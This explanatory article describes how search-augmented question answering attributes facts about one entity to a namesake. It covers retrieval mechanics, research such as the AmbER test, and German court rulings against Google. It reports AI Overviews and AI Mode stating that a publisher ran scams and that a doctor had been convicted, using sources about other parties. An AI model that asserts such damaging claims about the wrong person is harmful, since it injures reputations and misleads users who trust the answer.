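# How Documents About the Wrong Entity Mislead Search-Augmented Question Answering

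## How search-augmented question answering works and where a wrong document enters

In search-augmented question answering, a system looks up documents relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer from them. Researchers usually call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. AI summaries above web search results work this way, as do chatbots that answer from a company's own files. The lookup supplies facts that the model did not learn in training and lets the answer cite a source.

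Search-augmented question answering can produce a wrong answer even when the documents it retrieves are accurate. This happens when the system retrieves a document about a different company, university, town or person with the same or a similar name, and attributes that document's facts to the entity in the question. Such a document is a wrong-entity document.

### One question, followed through

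In an invented example, two towns are named Harrowmere, one in Ontario and the other in Tasmania. Someone asks when the public library in Harrowmere, Ontario, opened.

*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to resemble those in industry. Before any question arrives, software cuts every document in one of the two test collections into passages of 128 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with 25 tokens of overlap between neighbours. When a question comes in, the retriever scores the passages against it and keeps the best eight. A second model, the reranker, compares those eight with the question again and keeps five. The reader, which is the language model that writes the answer, gets the question, the five passages and an instruction to answer from them, to state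 when it cannot answer, and to cite the id of the document it used.

The reader never gets the rest of those documents. A page headed "Harrowmere, Tasmania" may name the state once, at the top, and a passage from its middle will not repeat it. So the retriever might return these two:

> A. The Harrowmere public library opened in 1911 in a former grain store on Mill Street.

> B. The council of Harrowmere, Ontario, bought the old customs house in 1934 and began lending books there that autumn.

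Passage A comes from the Tasmanian page. Passage B holds the right answer, which makes it the gold passage.

Retrievers score passages in two main ways. The first, lexical retrieval, counts shared words and gives rare words more weight, usually with the BM25 formula. The important words in the question are "public", "library", "Harrowmere", "Ontario" and "open". Passage A matches four of them (if "opened" counts as "open") and passage B matches two. Passage A therefore ranks first unless "Ontario" is rare enough in the collection to outweigh "public", "library" and "open" together.

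Embedding retrieval, also called dense retrieval, compares texts by meaning. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings: cos(q, p) = q·p / (|q| |p|). Passage B does better under this score because lending books is close in meaning to a library, and Passage A also does well. Either way, the reader can easily write that the library in Harrowmere, Ontario, opened in 1911 and cite a real page about a real Harrowmere library.

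### Why similarity does not establish identity

A cosine score reflects everything in a passage, and the place name is only one of many things that affect it. The calculation does not include a check that the question and the passage refer to the same Harrowmere.

In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Amin (2026) indexed 508,714 passages from the risk sections that 5,210 companies had filed with the US securities regulator. For a question about the manufacturing and supply-chain risks Moderna had disclosed, the embedding retriever returned eight passages, all from other companies: Entegris, Hayward Holdings, Open Text, Arrowhead Pharmaceuticals and NVIDIA. All eight discuss supply-chain risk. Retrieval for the same question had succeeded when the index held only one month of filings, so the failure came from the larger number of other companies in the index.

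The experiment supports a slightly weaker claim than Amin's conclusion that an embedding does not encode which company a passage belongs to. The passages were longer than the embedding model could take in, and the number retrieved was fixed at eight. Amin grants that either setting may have contributed to the result. The embedding model was also small. Companies tend to write "we" in these sections, so many of Moderna's own passages may not contain the word "Moderna".

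*Domain-Specific Text Embedding Models for Entity Resolution* (Narayana, Srivardhani and Konda, 2026) tested more directly whether embeddings capture identity, using synthetic records in groups of three. One group has a record for Horizon Technologies Limited in London, another for the same firm with its name and address abbreviated, and a third for a Horizon Technologies Limited in Manchester, which counts as a different firm. Across 2,000 such groups, two widely used models scored the matching pair at least 0.10 higher in cosine similarity than the non-matching pair only 60.85% and 64.25% of the time. After training on similar groups, the figures rose to 98.60% and 93.10%. Training can therefore make embeddings better at distinguishing entities, but it is less clear how far this carries over to real documents, since the training and test records followed the same templates and a real firm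 might well have offices in both cities.

Lexical retrieval helps with part of the problem. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains that word-matching systems require a document to share words with the query, while embeddings only approximate this overlap and do badly on rare names and serial numbers. A lexical retriever would have given weight to the word "Moderna". It doesn't help with two towns called Harrowmere, because the name matches both.

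### When the system searches more than once

A multi-hop question requires a chain of facts, each of which helps find the next. Search agents, which are built largely to answer such questions, are language models that decide what to look up, read the results and search again before answering.

*SearchSkill* (2026) defines the loop formally. At step t, the model has a history h_t, which contains the question, its earlier actions and everything retrieved so far. It either answers or issues a new query u_t. The retriever R returns passages e_t = R(u_t), and the query and passages join the history for the next step. In an example from *DetouR* (2026), the answer depends on Nancy Lincoln's husband, so the agent must infer that he is the next person to search for. Google says its AI Overviews and AI Mode may use a related process, running several searches on subtopics of one question.

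A user now asks where the architect of the public library in Harrowmere, Ontario, trained. The first search returns the Tasmanian page, which names Edith Carrow as the library's architect. The agent then searches for "Edith Carrow architect training" and retrieves accurate pages about her. The new query no longer includes "Harrowmere", and none of the later results concern a namesake, so someone who checked only the last step would find no mistake.

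More searching can also correct the answer, since a later query may retrieve the Ontario page and reveal the conflict. But in the scheme that *DetouR* describes, the final selection draws on everything retrieved along the way, so a wrong-entity document from the first search can still reach the reader.

### Four kinds of unhelpful text

Retrieval returns a lot of text that does not answer the question, and most of it has nothing to do with namesakes. For the Harrowmere library, we can distinguish four kinds of such text.

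| Kind of text | Example |
|---|---|
| Random | Basalt forms when lava cools quickly. |
| Related but unhelpful | The library in Harrowmere, Ontario, lends more novels than anything else. |
| True, but about another entity | The Harrowmere public library opened in 1911. (From the Tasmanian page.) |
| False | The public library in Harrowmere, Ontario, opened in 1911. |

Random text harms accuracy the least, and *MUDDLE* (2026) cites earlier work in which some off-topic documents even helped. But *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that adding two irrelevant passages beside the gold one made two models' stated confidence a poorer guide to whether their answers were right.

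Related text is more dangerous than unrelated text, and better retrieval can increase the danger. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave a model a question with one passage that did not answer it, told the model to decline in such a case, and measured the probability that it would answer anyway. Unhelpful passages near the top of the ranking distracted models more than those lower down. Adding a reranker raised the average distraction in the top positions, presumably because an unhelpful passage that both the retriever and the reranker score highly is also likely to mislead the model that answers the question. Passages that look relevant but do not support the correct answer, such as a page about a namesake, are called hard negatives.

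The literature has no agreed category for true statements about the wrong entity. Amiraz and colleagues classify them under related topics. Their example, for a question about when Abraham Lincoln was born, is a sentence giving the birth date of his son Robert Todd Lincoln. Liu and colleagues have a class for passages that contain the right sort of relation but not the entity asked about, which fits a passage about another person's birthday better than one about another town with the same name. *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Kim, 2025) uses only two classes, irrelevant and factually wrong, so a page about the other Harrowmere would have to count as irrelevant. Only *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares such text with a false passage that supports the same wrong answer.

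A filter for off-topic text will keep the Tasmanian passage because it is about a library in Harrowmere, and a fact-checker will also keep it because it is true.

### How names collide

The clearest case is two entities with identical names. ROR (2022), a public registry of research organisations, has two records whose primary name is Northwestern University, one in the United States and one in the Philippines. Only other details, such as the web address and location, distinguish them. People who share a name can be confused in the same way. Amin also tested a system in which a language model wrote database queries, and it merged three different people called Lozano into one. Amin counted six falsehoods in 180 attempts across three systems, and all six came from shared surnames. Improving the database description had made matters worse, because the model began to answer questions it had previously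 refused.

Near-identical names pose a different problem, since a useful system has to allow some differences in spelling. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) compares matching on short runs of letters with matching on embeddings. Letter matching links the misspelling "Montegomery" to "Montgomery" but cannot link "OKC" to "Oklahoma City", while embeddings handle "OKC" but may miss the misspelling. A system that allows such differences would also accept the name of a neighbouring town, Harrowmore, as a match.

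Organizations with unrelated full names can share an acronym. The US National Cancer Institute goes by NCI, and so does Australia's National Computational Infrastructure. Translation can also give two organizations the same name. ROR's *Relationships and hierarchies* reproduces the American institute's record, which includes the French name Institut National du Cancer, also the name of France's own cancer agency. In interviews for *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry* (2025), practitioners described one abbreviation standing for different things in different documents within firms' internal files.

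Former names create the opposite problem, because a document that uses a different name can be about the right entity. ROR keeps an organisation's old names in the same record as its current one. When an organisation closes and passes its work to another, ROR keeps two records and links them as predecessor and successor. Suppose the Ontario library was once called the Customs House Library. A page under that name is good evidence, and a system that rejects it loses the answer. Suppose instead that a Mechanics' Institute ran a reading room in the town from 1889 and later handed its books to the council. The 1889 date then applies to the institute, not the library, although a local historian might reasonably treat the two as one institution.

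*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) found that embedding retrievers score a document higher when it uses the same form of a name as the query, such as "NYC" in both. This is another reason retrievers cope poorly with old names, since a page about the right library under its old name could rank below a page about the wrong library under the current one.

### Where the error enters, and where something can stop it

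A document about the wrong entity can affect the answer at three points: retrieval, reading, and a check on the finished answer. Leung and colleagues sort RAG errors into sixteen types by the stage that caused them. None of the types is specific to wrong-entity errors, but their scheme shows where such an error would fit.

Retrieval, taken broadly, includes splitting documents into passages and reranking those passages. Splitting can separate a passage from the name of the entity it describes. In one of their examples, the system missed the passage explaining why the Philippines is prone to typhoons because the passage said only "the country". The Harrowmere case is closest to the error type they call semantic drift, in which passages match a query's keywords but not its intent. Their automatic classifier did not assign semantic drift as the main label for any of the 832 wrong answers it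 sorted in one English test set. This is only weak evidence that the problem is rare, because returning the Tasmanian page and missing the Ontario one also counts as "missed retrieval", the most common label, with 229 cases. The classifier's choice of the responsible stage also matched that of human annotators only 57.8% of the time.

The surest way to prevent the error at this point is to identify the entity before ranking any text. Amin's third system first matched a person or company to its official identifier, then fetched documents by that identifier. It passed all 15 attempts at questions like the Moderna one. Embedding retrieval passed 3 of 15, and failed mostly because of missing citations. Amin expects an ordinary retriever that filters by company identifier to do about as well.

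Errors can also occur in the next step, reading. If passages A and B both reach the reader and it answers 1911, the reader is at fault. Leung and colleagues' classifier would classify the error that way, since it attributes a wrong answer to the reader whenever more than half of the necessary passages reached it. If only passage A arrives, the retriever failed first, but the reader could still decline to answer for lack of evidence, which is called abstention.

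It can do so only if its input shows which Harrowmere the passage describes. Amin's embedding system labelled every retrieved passage with its company's name, and in 60 attempts it refused 39 times and made no statement that was scored as false. The labels probably helped, though Amin did not test the system without them. The scoring could also have missed this kind of error, because an answer that attributed another firm's risks to Moderna without citing a source would have counted as uncited rather than false. Twelve answers were counted as uncited. *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* (2026) presents a labelling method in which a language model identifies the main subject of each passage and the system puts that name before every sentence it retrieves. To distinguish two towns with the same name, the label would have to include the state or province.

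The last point is a check on the finished answer, which the system that Leung and colleagues built lacks. The reader writes the citations itself, so they show which document it cited but don't test whether the citation is correct. A grounding check tests this by comparing each claim with its source. If the claim is that the Harrowmere public library opened in 1911 and the source is passage A, the check will find a perfect match unless it also establishes which Harrowmere each of them refers to.

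## A publisher mistaken for another company: the Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop telling users that a publishing house ran scams. The accusation had appeared in an AI Overview, the summary that Google's software writes above its search results, and part of it came from a warning about a different business. The judgment, LG München I (2026), reproduces the overviews and describes the pages they linked to, so readers can trace the mistake from the query to the answer.

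A Munich publisher and its subsidiary brought the case. The publisher has twelve imprints and an online shop called Verlagshaus24. The subsidiary publishes books and magazines on technology and history under the name GeraMond. The published judgment leaves out most company names, but they still appear in the AI Overviews it reproduces.

### What the overviews claimed

When someone typed "Verlagshaus24" into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam". Anyone who accepted the suggestion was in effect asking whether Verlagshaus24 was a scam, and on 20 January 2026 Google's AI Overview for that search began with "Yes".

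According to the overview, Verlagshaus24 was known for dubious business practices, especially in connection with subscription traps. It gave two other names in brackets, Medienverlag 24 and SEO Dienstleistungs-GmbH. ("Verlag" means publisher, and both Verlagshaus24 and Medienverlag 24 contain that word and the number 24.) The overview then listed alleged warning signs, including that the firm operated under different names to make itself hard to trace, with Medienverlag 24, SEO Dienstleistungs-GmbH, "GeraMont Verlag" and VGBahn as examples. It ended with advice to refuse unjustified demands, object by registered letter and find a specialist lawyer.

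Several names would ordinarily suggest several businesses. Once the software had merged them, the extra names became evidence of deceit.

The overview of 26 January was shorter but went further. It described Verlagshaus24 as "also known as Medienverlag24", which presented the two as a single business. It also added the accusation that customers received unexpected invoices for business listings and "Premium Gold packages" after phone calls that many of them could not remember.

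The change between the two dates may be due to chance. Another regional court, LG Berlin II (2026), recorded in a trademark dispute over perfumes that Google's software writes a new text for every search and that its answers therefore cannot be reliably repeated.

The publishers submitted a sworn statement that they had no connection with Medienverlag24 or SEO Dienstleistungs-GmbH. Google offered nothing specific to rebut it, and the Munich court treated the alleged connection as untrue. The court made no finding about how those two companies do business, so the accusations against them remain allegations.

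### The page behind the accusation

The first source listed in both overviews was a law firm's article with a title beginning "Vorsicht vor" ("Beware of"). In paragraph 35 of the judgment, the court found that the article did not mention the publishers. None of the other linked pages connected the publishers with the other business or accused them of switching between its name and their own.

The accusation about phone calls is the easiest to trace. The court found that it recognisably came from the law firm's article, which was about another entity. Google's system had therefore retrieved that article and written its contents into an answer about Verlagshaus24.

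It is less clear why the system retrieved that article. The court thought that an ordinary list of search results would hardly have included it, and certainly not as the leading source for these claims. The similar names probably contributed. The word that autocomplete supplied, "Betrugsmasche", may have contributed too, since it matches a lawyer's warning about a scam much more closely than it matches a publisher's own pages.

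The case resembles the invented example of the two Harrowmere libraries. The Tasmanian page was accurate about its own library, but the Munich court did not have to establish whether the law firm's warning was accurate about its own subject, only that it was not about the publishers.

### From complaint to correction

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026 and sent the same letter by email. Google replied that day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, so they submitted the complaint again. According to the publishers, a search on 10 February still produced an overview similar in its main points. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

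Later overviews explicitly warned users not to confuse the publisher with the "dubious" business mentioned in similar contexts, so Google's system could evidently tell the two companies apart. Google attributed the change to a revision through machine learning, and the judgment does not establish whether the complaint led to it.

Google argued that after the correction, the case was no longer urgent and there was no risk of repetition. The court disagreed because Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if the text returned, and had said it could not rule out its algorithms producing the text again. The court's reasoning also seems technically right. If the software writes a new answer for each search, one correct answer is weak evidence that it has stopped confusing the two companies.

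### Why the court treated the overview as Google's own statement

German law allows people and companies to demand that an "interferer" (*Störer*) stop violating their rights, even if the interferer was not at fault. As a commentary on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) explains, a direct interferer causes the violation by its own conduct, while an indirect one contributes to it. Courts had long treated conventional search engines as indirect interferers. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled in 2018 that a search engine has to act only after someone points out a violation that is obvious at first glance, because it cannot reasonably check every page before linking to it.

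Google wanted the same rule for AI Overviews. LG München I instead held that Google was a direct interferer, partly because of how the overview was written. It answered the user's query with "Yes", added advice, and arranged the material under its own headings rather than following the linked pages. The court gave the most weight to claims that none of the linked pages made. Those claims could only be Google's, because Google had introduced the AI and controlled its algorithms.

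The court also compared the overview with autocomplete. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice had held that Google was in principle responsible for its suggested search terms but generally had to act only once it knew of a possible violation. The Munich court thought an overview went well beyond a suggested term because it gave the user an answer rather than a question.

The court also reasoned that the publishers could not have sued the law firm over the overview, because the firm had written nothing about them. If Google only had to act on obvious violations, the publishers might have had nobody to hold responsible. This matters especially for confused identities, because accurate statements about one company can become false statements about another without any source being at fault.

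#### Comparing the answer with its sources

In paragraph 39, the court held that Google could at least have checked the overview against the pages underlying it, which software can partly automate. Google only had to notice that the article it cited was not about Verlagshaus24, which is much less work than finding out who owned Medienverlag24.

In paragraph 45, the court left open whether Google's duty to check an overview begins only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained both by email and through the form. It refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. Google could compare an overview with its sources without contacting the people who wrote them, and had not done so even after the complaints.

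A comparison would probably have caught the claim about phone calls. It would not settle every case, because a page may use the right company's former name or not name the company at all. A missing name is a reason to look further. A comparison also cannot establish whether a customer's complaint about the right company is true, and the Munich case involved such complaints too.

### Google's defence and the claims it won

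Google argued that its "Overview with AI" merely displayed information from other websites, and that users could see this from the links. At the hearing, its lawyers added that users know not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The court answered that under press law, a newspaper is responsible for a headline that makes a complete statement, even if the article corrects it, because some people read only the headline. The overview also made a complete statement, and it carried no warning that it might be unreliable. The court added that an overview would be of little use if readers had to check every link. According to The Next Web's *A German court says Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, studies have found that barely 1 per cent of users click on a source in an AI Overview.

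Google also denied that the publishers had shown an obvious violation, saying it could not know whether they were connected with the other companies. This is a fair point about complaints in general, because a company that does trade under several names could also deny the connection. It is less persuasive here because Google's own links did not support the connection.

A further objection was that the overview did not name the operator of Verlagshaus24 and mentioned its subsidiary only in brackets. The court found that readers could recognise both companies.

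Google's strongest factual argument was that some of the criticism did concern the right company. It submitted customer reviews and forum posts that complained about paid subscriptions that never arrived, unjustified reminders, poor service and changes of name and web address. The court did not find that these complaints were true, or that most of them were false. It required Google to prove claims that could seriously damage a reputation, and reviews by unknown users were not sufficient proof.

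The court therefore banned claims on several different grounds, and only some of them involve confused identity.

| Claim about the publishers | Basis for the court's decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| They are connected with the other companies | A sworn statement denied it and no linked page supported it | Banned |
| They send invoices after phone calls that never took place | The law firm's article concerned somebody else | Banned for the operator of Verlagshaus24, the only one accused |
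| They run scams or use dubious practices | An opinion resting mainly on the untrue connection | Banned |
| They lure customers into subscription traps | The reviews complained about service, not about contracts made unknowingly | Banned |
| They demand payment again, change names, withhold digital content and ignore customers | Google did not show that this was true | Banned |
| They work with a debt collector | The publishers did not show that this was false | Not banned |
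| They sell subscriptions dubiously and collect debts | The court found no such statement in either overview | Not banned |

German law protects opinions much more strongly than false statements of fact. The court accepted that the accusation of dubious practices was an opinion, but gave it little protection because its main factual basis was untrue and it was the output of an algorithm rather than anyone's conviction.

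The publishers lost on the claim that they work with a debt collector because merely working with one is not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, and their sworn statement did not cover the point. The court's other refusal is harder to follow. The 20 January overview, as the judgment reproduces it, ends with a warning about a known scheme that sells subscriptions "in a dubious way" and collects debts. Perhaps the court read those words as describing the scheme and not the publishers. It called this second claim, at most, a conclusion that readers might draw for themselves.

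Google had to pay 80 per cent of the court costs, and each breach of the order can bring a fine of up to €250,000. The order is a preliminary injunction from a regional court, so it does not finally settle the dispute or bind other courts. On 15 June, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google was set to appeal. In a later statement, quoted in *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (The Decoder, 2026), Google repeated its argument about links, saying that "people can dig deeper and verify". Lawyers writing in October still relied on the Munich judgment and did not mention a decision on appeal.

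### A doctor and another man's conviction

By then a second German court had followed it. On 24 September 2026 the Aachen Regional Court issued an injunction (8 O 268/26) over answers in Google's AI Mode, a part of Google Search where AI writes longer replies. This case also involved confused identity, but the accusation was much more serious.

The applicant had been a senior doctor and professor at a university hospital until the end of June 2026. On 28 August, a colleague alerted him to the AI answer that appeared when someone searched for his name with "Freistellung", the German term for releasing an employee from duties (Pfitzer, 2026, *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*). According to the answer, he had harassed his secretary on a business trip, lost his post, received a suspended sentence for sexual coercion and then accepted a six-figure settlement (Schebitz, 2026, *Google haftet für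 KI-Falschaussagen*). None of this was true of him, and he had never even faced a criminal complaint.

The events concerned another former professor, who had apparently also held a senior position at the same hospital. Neither account reports that the two men shared a name. The newspaper articles linked as sources did not name the doctor, so his name probably came from the search query, and the shared hospital and similar seniority probably made the match look plausible. When an article mentions only an unnamed "former chief physician", a language model can fill in the name from the question. Labelling each passage with its subject's name would help only if the article, or something else, identified that subject.

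On the day he learned of the text, the doctor asked Google to delete it, but Google told him it would take no action. His lawyers sent a formal warning on 15 September, which also failed, and further searches brought up similar text. The court then issued the injunction without hearing Google, as Löffel Abrar's *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?* reports, so Google's side of the case is largely missing from the decision.

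The Aachen judges expressly relied on the Munich reasoning in finding that AI Mode had combined material from different sources into new statements and that Google was responsible for them. They had a sworn statement from the doctor and knew independently that the criminal case had been against someone else. The two complaints also counted against Google, so the decision does not settle whether Google would have been liable before anyone complained.

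The judges proposed a different check, in which Google would put the doctor's objections to its own AI. They thought the AI would have concluded that the statements were false. Perhaps it would have, but a model that drops a claim because someone disputes it might drop a true claim just as readily, and a convicted person could raise the same objection. Comparing the answer with the newspaper articles, as the Munich court suggested, would have been a better check, because the articles did not name the doctor.

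Other German cases about AI answers involve different problems. The Berlin perfume dispute was about trademarks, and an application that failed before the Frankfurt Regional Court in 2025 was about a disputed medical description (heise online, *Lawsuit against Google AI*). According to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), the Munich and Berlin cases both raise the question of when a platform must treat what its AI writes as its own statement. That question is easier to answer for confused identity than for most errors, because often no third party made the false statement.

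### Two North American cases without a ruling on liability

In December 2025, the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after seeing an AI Overview that wrongly attributed another man's convictions for sexual offences to him. The First Nation later apologised. MacIsaac said the false information came from articles about a man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname.

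The Munich court had to judge how the overview might affect the publishers' business. MacIsaac suffered actual harm, because an organiser believed the answer and acted on it. The organiser could have followed the links, and Google's argument about verification relies on people doing so. But someone deciding whether to let a performer near an audience has a strong reason to act on a warning quickly.

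Google responded that AI Overviews change often and that it uses examples of its features misinterpreting web content or missing context to improve its systems. MacIsaac sued Google but discontinued the suit in July 2026, so his claim that Google defamed him remains an allegation.

An earlier American case, *Battle v. Microsoft*, began in 2023 in a federal court in Maryland. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace entrepreneur and educator, alleged that Microsoft's search engine Bing had merged him with Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to wage war against the United States. According to his complaint, the AI-written summary described his own career and then, after the word "However", the other man's eighteen-year prison sentence. Each part matched a real person, but joining them with "However" implied that both were about the same man.

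Apart from the middle name, the two names differed only in the order of two letters, so a system that tolerates spelling mistakes could easily have treated them as the same. Their careers would have distinguished them more reliably. In October 2024 the judge sent the dispute to private arbitration at Microsoft's request, without deciding whether a company is liable when its search engine combines information about two people in this way.

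## Retrievers that prefer the better-known namesake: the AmbER test

Researchers can rerun a retriever on a fixed collection of documents to see why a page about the wrong entity came first. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (Chen, Gudipati and colleagues, 2021) introduced AmbER, a test built on names that several entities share, and found that retrievers did much worse when a question concerned the less famous entity.

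One example is "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?" The answer is the trombone, because the question is about a musician named Abe Lincoln. One retriever ranked the president's Wikipedia page first and the musician's sixth.

### How the test works

AmbER stands for Ambiguous Entity Retrieval. Each AmbER set is a group of entities that share a name, plus queries that each give enough detail to identify one of them. Chen and colleagues generated the sets automatically from Wikidata, a public database of facts.

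To build the AmbER test, researchers first collected names that several entities share. In each group, they counted the entity with the most Wikipedia page views in October 2019 as the popular one, and dropped groups where its lead was under 10 per cent. They kept only the kinds of fact that applied to just one member of the group. "What sport does Napoleon play?" works because only one of the Napoleons in the set, a rugby player, has a sport listed.

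Software turned each remaining fact into queries for three tasks. In question answering, the system answers an ordinary question. In slot filling, it gets a name and a property, such as "Nike" and "country", and supplies the value. In fact checking, it judges whether a claim is true. This produced about 79,000 queries, each with a Wikipedia page as its gold document.

Humans find the queries easy. Seven volunteers worked through about 120 questions, choosing from three candidate pages for each. They picked the right page every time when the question was about a person and 97.9% of the time when it was about another kind of entity. On the same choices, the best retrievers were right 79.6% of the time for people and 74.1% for other entities.

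However, AmbER provides little evidence about how retrievers handle cases like the two towns called Harrowmere. Outside the collection about people, the entities that share a name are of different types, such as Apple the company and Apple the band. Questions about cities and businesses make up less than 1% of that part of the test.

### What the 2021 retrievers got wrong

Chen and colleagues tested four retrievers. TF-IDF matches words, much as BM25 does, and DPR compares embeddings. BLINK and Bootleg use entity linking, meaning they predict which Wikipedia entity a name refers to. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each retriever ranked the right page first.

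| Retriever | People: more popular | People: less popular | Other entities: more popular | Other entities: less popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 28.2 | 7.3 | 21.7 | 5.4 |
| DPR | 19.6 | 7.9 | 49.2 | 22.2 |
| BLINK | 40.5 | 24.6 | 44.7 | 24.9 |
| Bootleg | 77.1 | 59.1 | 69.5 | 49.3 |

All four also did worse on the less popular entity in slot filling and fact checking, and the difference tended to grow with the gap in popularity.

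A retriever can score low without confusing two namesakes, so Chen and colleagues also counted how often a namesake's page outranked the right one. They summarise this error as about twice as likely for the less popular entity, but their detailed figures suggest a larger gap, with ratios from just over two to about ten. For questions about people, DPR ranked a namesake above the right page 2.6% of the time for the popular person and 27.0% for a less popular one. Still, most of DPR's failures on less popular people did not involve a namesake outranking the right page, and often it simply failed to find the person.

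The main problem was retrieval, not the reader. Given the right page, a question-answering model scored 85.1 on popular non-human entities and 81.8 on less popular ones. Given DPR's top twenty documents instead, it scored 31.3 and 20.4.

### Why the famous namesake ranks first

The preference begins in the training data. *TABi* (Leszczynski, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reports that "George Washington" referred to the president 93% of the time in a sample of Wikipedia. During training, a retriever is given a query, the right document and some wrong ones, and its embeddings are adjusted so that the right document scores higher. A retriever that always picks the president for that name will be right 93% of the time, so training does little to teach it about George Washington the baseball player.

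Embeddings also depend heavily on names. Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025), in *What is in a name?*, replaced the names of people and countries in film summaries and compared the resulting versions with one another. The plots were identical, but average cosine similarity ranged from 0.68 to 0.89 across 14 models. A shared name will therefore rank both namesakes' pages above most other documents, and their order will depend on the rest of the query and on what the model associates with the name.

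Those associations can include the answer itself. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) gave eight retrievers pairs of sentences that differed only in the answer they contained. The more strongly a model favoured one answer before it processed either sentence, the more it tended to favour the sentence containing that answer. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.52, and the highest was for Qwen3-Embedding-4B, one of the newest models. Avigad and colleagues did not test namesakes, but a model is more likely to have learned facts about the more famous one, so the same tendency would probably rank that namesake's page higher.

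#### A worked example

Suppose the Tasmanian Harrowmere is much better known than the one in Ontario. Imagine an embedding with only four numbers, which measure how strongly a text relates to the name Harrowmere, libraries, Tasmania and Ontario. The page about the Tasmanian library has the embedding (6, 5, 4, 0), and the page about the Ontario library has (6, 5, 0, 4).

Someone searches for "Harrowmere public library", and the query's embedding is (6, 5, 3, 0). The 3 reflects a link to Tasmania, which the user never mentioned, because "Harrowmere" nearly always meant the Tasmanian town in the training text.

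The name and the topic add 6×6 + 5×5 = 61 to the dot product for both pages. The association with Tasmania adds 3×4 = 12 for the Tasmanian page only. Dividing by the lengths of the embeddings gives the cosine scores in the first row below.

| Query | Embedding | Tasmanian page | Ontario page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrowmere public library | (6, 5, 3, 0) | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Harrowmere public library Ontario | (6, 5, 3, 2) | 0.97 | 0.91 |
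| Harrowmere public library Ontario Canada | (6, 5, 3, 4) | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Adding "Ontario" narrows the gap, but the wrong page still ranks first. The order changes only when the last number in the query exceeds 3, which is the strength of the association with Tasmania.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and no single number cleanly represents a province. A good model might also weaken the link to Tasmania when the query includes "Ontario", but models can miss such details. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) describes embedding models that failed to retrieve passages containing the query's own words, although BM25 found those passages.

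### Does the bias persist?

Later work soon improved on the 2021 scores. Leszczynski and colleagues trained an embedding retriever on several tasks at once and taught it to group queries by type of entity, such as athlete or politician. Averaged over AmbER's tasks, it ranked the right page first for 74.3% of queries about popular entities and 72.1% of those about less popular ones. The gap had almost closed, so embedding retrievers don't have to prefer the famous namesake. Entity types would help less with the two Harrowmeres, since both are towns.

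Many newer general-purpose models still have trouble with obscure entities. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of widely varying popularity. With the embedding model NV-Embed, the top ten passages contained the answer for 89.9% of questions about frequently mentioned entities but only 55.0% of those about rare ones. BM25 did better on rare entities (62.6%) than on frequently mentioned ones (53.8%). NV-Embed's gap may arise partly because more passages mention a famous entity's details, which gives the retriever more chances to find the answer. Training data also matters. When Zhang and colleagues trained an older embedding model on generated questions about rare entities, its score on rare entities rose from 52.3% to 74.5%.

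Giving retrievers knowledge about entities directly also helps. *Dynamic Injection of Entity Knowledge into Dense Retrievers* (Yamada, Ri and colleagues, 2025) adds a separate embedding for each entity a text might mention. This raised one widely used model's score from 71.0% to 76.8% on a test with many rare entities.

Model size may matter. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) compared three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding on 20 difficult groups of names, including one with "Treaty of Paris (1763)", "Treaty of Paris" and "Paris". The two larger models reliably separated closely related entities from distant ones, while the smallest did not. The evidence is encouraging but weak, because the researchers judged the rankings by hand and some of the names already included a distinguishing date.

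Unlike AmbER, these newer tests don't pair a famous entity with an obscure namesake. They show that rare entities are still harder to find, but they don't measure how often a current embedding model would choose the wrong entity when two share a name.

#### When the smaller town intrudes

On the live web, search can also return a lesser-known namesake instead of the better-known one. In July 2026, Żatuchin sent 2,400 requests to four current models with web search, asking them to recommend estate agents, car dealers and insurance brokers in European cities (*Who Gets Named*, 2026). Some answers about Warsaw cited car dealers in Warsaw, Indiana.

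Businesses in same-named American towns accounted for 4.7% of the citations for Warsaw, 1.9% for Dublin and 1.4% for Amsterdam. For Vilnius and Tallinn, which have no American namesake, American local businesses made up 0.2% and 0.1%. Żatuchin has a commercial interest in the subject because his company measures how visible businesses are to AI and sells the results, but the contrast between the cities is hard to explain without the shared names.

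Warsaw, Poland, is much more famous than Warsaw, Indiana, so fame alone cannot explain these errors. The number of pages that match the whole query may matter more. The Indiana town has many car dealers with English-language websites, and most of the prompts were in English.

### Adding a distinguishing detail

One remedy is to add detail to the query. Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *"PRISM" Is Not All You Need*, tested this on research papers that share a name, including 148 called PRISM. They gave retrievers either the name alone or the name plus three words from the paper's abstract, and had them rank the titles of all the papers with that name. With the extra words, BM25 ranked the right paper first 70.6% of the time, up from 30.8%, and MiniLM, a small embedding model, did so 74.0% of the time, up from 32.0%. A language model that read the same query and titles reached 89.2%.

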